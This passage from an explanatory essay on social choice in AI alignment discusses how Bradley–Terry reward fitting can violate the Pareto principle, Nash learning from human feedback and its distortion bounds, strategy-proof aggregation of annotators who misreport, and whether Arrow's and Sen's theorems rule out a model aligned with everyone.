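Everyone values accuracy twice as much as detail, so they all rank answer A first, C second and B last. Suppose the squares of the two fitted weights must add up to 1. A differs from the other two answers mainly in detail, so a large weight on detail gives a much higher probability to the correct result in both of A's comparisons. B and C are so similar that ranking them correctly hardly lowers the loss. The best fit has weights of about 0.998 for detail and 0.055 for accuracy, which puts C below B even though everyone prefers C.

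If all the annotators agreed, removing the limit on the weights would solve the problem. But when annotators disagree, the data contain opposite choices on the same pair, and a large gap in scores makes one of those choices very improbable. Disagreement therefore limits the weights even when the company sets no limit.

Unanimity is rare among large numbers of annotators, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a company trains a model on a few written principles and uses one of them to judge each comparison. The principles then take the place of voters, and an answer that is less helpful and more toxic than another could get the higher reward.

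A more flexible formula doesn't guarantee a solution. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the Pareto principle can also fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of a fixed size. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, identify a further difficulty. Suppose the annotators are Ann, Ben and Cat, and two of the three prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the park. A perfect fit would need the preferred building's score to be higher by log 2 in each comparison, but the three gaps must add up to zero, so no scores can fit. This cycle shows up only if the formula's features are rich enough to tell all three buildings apart. When Dong and colleagues fitted rewards to real data, including people's ratings of jokes and sushi, the total error was often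 lowest with a moderate number of features.

Researchers have tried several repairs. Ge and colleagues' rule starts from Copeland's ranking and follows it as closely as a linear reward allows without violating the Pareto principle. This works if every annotator's preferences are linear, but it doesn't use the usual method of minimising a loss. Hollender and Kraiczy keep that method and change the data. If the comparisons cover all directions in the space of features evenly, and the answers in each pair are equally far apart, a linear reward satisfies the Pareto principle under suitable assumptions, though it can still contradict a consistent set of majorities.

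Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, allow each answer a separate correction to its linear score and look for the smallest total correction that meets both requirements. Such corrections always exist when the majorities don't form a cycle. If they do form one, the method ignores enough majorities to break it. But a correction for one answer can't help with an answer that nobody has seen, so a second method penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On data from a real deliberation, the resulting linear rewards had 16.12% fewer violations than the Bradley–Terry fit. This improvement is useful but partial, and the experiment tested reward scores, not a language model trained on them.

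### Nash learning

We could also avoid scores altogether. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a method that treats training as a zero-sum game between two versions of a model. Both answer the same prompt, and each version's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer its answer. The target is an equilibrium strategy, which is at least as likely to win as to lose against any opponent. In practice, developers approximate this strategy by training a model against its own earlier versions or mixtures of them.

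For one prompt and a fixed list of answers, the result is a maximal lottery, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recognises. The model would always give the novelist the blunt answer, because that answer beats both others by 3 to 2. It would recommend the park, the library and the clinic each a third of the time. Copeland's rule leaves those three tied, and *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that such ties are common. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the game, but Halpern and colleagues warn that a near copy can, however small the difference.

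Nash learning also has a guarantee about welfare. Suppose annotator *i*'s true reward for each answer is between 0 and 1, and the annotator prefers *y* to *z* with probability σ(η(*r*ᵢ(*y*) − *r*ᵢ(*z*))). A larger η means more reliable choices. With η = 10, an annotator picks the better answer 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 0.1, and over 99% if it is higher by 0.5. A method's distortion is the highest possible average reward divided by the average reward the method achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons.

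In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved that for large η the distortion of Nash learning is at most about η/2. No method that uses only one anonymous comparison from each annotator can have a lower distortion. Training on Bradley–Terry scores has a distortion of at least about η without a penalty for changing the model. With the penalty, its distortion can be far higher if the answers that annotators compare differ from those the model usually gives. The bound for Nash learning still holds in that case.

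Although this is a strong result about methods, it gives users only a weak guarantee. With η = 20, the model could deliver as little as about a tenth of the possible welfare under the formula. The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more reliable, because someone who nearly always picks the better answer reveals almost nothing about how much better it is.

An average over all users can also hide a group that does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a version that gives nearly the same guarantee to every group on a predefined list, even if the groups overlap. In experiments with people's coffee ratings and ratings generated by a language model, this version lowered distortion for every group evaluated.

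### Annotators who misreport

All these results assume honest annotators. In the novelist example, suppose two of the three annotators who prefer the blunt answer pretend to like the hedged one least. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, the blunt answer now beats the hedged answer by 6 to 5, instead of losing by 7 to 6. The reward model will rank the answers in the order of these scores.

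In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied a method that fits a linear reward for each annotator and maximises the average. They proved that one annotator who disagrees with all the others can distort the result by claiming to care enormously about a feature that nobody really cares about. In the worst case, the resulting model has almost no value to the group, although a very good one was available.

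They also proved that a method that prevents such lies altogether (a "strategy-proof" method) can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible welfare when there are *k* annotators, and more data doesn't help. This is because, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a method must in the worst case either follow one annotator or choose between two fixed options. A strategy-proof method may usually perform better than this worst-case bound.

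Kleine Buening and colleagues fit separate weights for each annotator and take the median weight on each feature, using cautious estimates where data are scarce. Like the median rule for the park's budget, their method relies on a restricted domain. The model must be able to adjust the average amount of each feature without affecting the others, which is doubtful for features such as detail and brevity. If it can, annotators gain little by lying, and the gain shrinks as each of them makes more comparisons. The model also approaches the best possible one with more annotators and comparisons. Other researchers have adapted VCG payments to annotators, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

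Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from known linear preferences instead of noisy comparisons. If a model faces a series of choices between two options, people can vote on each choice separately. Majority voting on two options is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody gains by lying, and this holds for the whole series because each person's total welfare is the sum of the results. A random dictatorship is also strategy-proof, and a single model can reproduce its average effect on everyone's welfare without picking a person at random each time. The paper calculates how such methods would affect people's welfare, using real preferences about chatbot answers, kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, in which someone must decide whom a runaway tram will hit. The calculations show who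 would gain and lose, but they don't test whether real annotators would lie.

### Does Arrow's theorem rule out a model aligned with everyone?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Arrow's impossibility theorem that no unique voting rule allows people to train a model by RLHF while respecting democratic norms. Mishra also concludes, from Sen's impossibility theorem about rights, that no model can be aligned with everyone. Mishra recommends that companies publish their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users.

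The first conclusion is right that companies have a choice to make, and the blunt and hedged answers show why they should disclose it. But Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent a company from treating annotators equally. An ideal Bradley–Terry fit treats them equally but violates independence, as the Borda count does. Conitzer and colleagues argue that a rule that uses only rankings has to give up independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes.

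Mishra's second conclusion is less secure. In Mishra's example, a model can output that a political party is fascist, that it isn't, or that the matter is complicated. From best to worst, one annotator ranks these outputs "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra gives annotators the final say over certain pairs and finds an inconsistency, but the second annotator's ranking satisfies every requirement in the example. It puts "not fascist" above "complicated", as that annotator wants, and "complicated" above "fascist", as both want. To produce Sen's cycle, the second annotator would have to prefer "fascist" to "not fascist" and both to "complicated".

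Sen's theorem still holds, but it applies to a single social outcome. A chatbot can give Ann and Ben different answers, just as each can choose the colour of their own walls. The conflict returns if Ann also cares what the chatbot tells Ben, as Prude cared what Lewd read. That is quite likely for politics, but less so for advice about a novel.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest several ways to use this freedom. A company could build separate models for different groups, have a model choose its answers at random, or have it list several typical answers in one response. These approaches are sensible for many questions, but they have drawbacks. Separate models may divide people unnecessarily or conflict with one another. Halpern and colleagues add that a model tailored to one person may reinforce that person's existing beliefs. Random answers suit questions of taste much better than questions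 about the dose of a medicine.

Another possibility is to collect more information about people's preferences. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley suggested in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that AI systems might escape Arrow's theorem because they don't have to treat different people's preferences as incomparable. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that comparisons of answers can't always show which of two models even one person would prefer. Suppose one model gives better medical advice and the other tells better jokes. Ann and Ben may agree about every pair of answers, yet Ann may want the first model and Ben the second, because they care about different prompts. Asking how much they would pay for each improvement would show which model each of them prefers.

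*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can reliably find the model with the highest average reward across a group without some information about who made which comparison. One of its proofs uses a version of Arrow's theorem. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons from each annotator, instead of one, are enough to work out how different kinds of preferences are distributed in the population, under certain assumptions about the structure of those preferences. A company could then aim for the highest average reward or give more weight to people who would otherwise do badly.

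Willingness to pay doesn't settle how to compare one person's gain with another's when some people are richer than others. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to relying on preferences. A preference looks the same whether it comes from a considered value, an addiction or social pressure, and it doesn't include a reason that others could question. They want models to represent people's values and the reasons behind them, but acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical.

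These alternatives also don't cover every use of AI. A model that allocates donated kidneys can't satisfy families with different values by giving the same kidney to two patients. It could hold a lottery, but someone would first have to decide which patients to include and how large a chance each should get.
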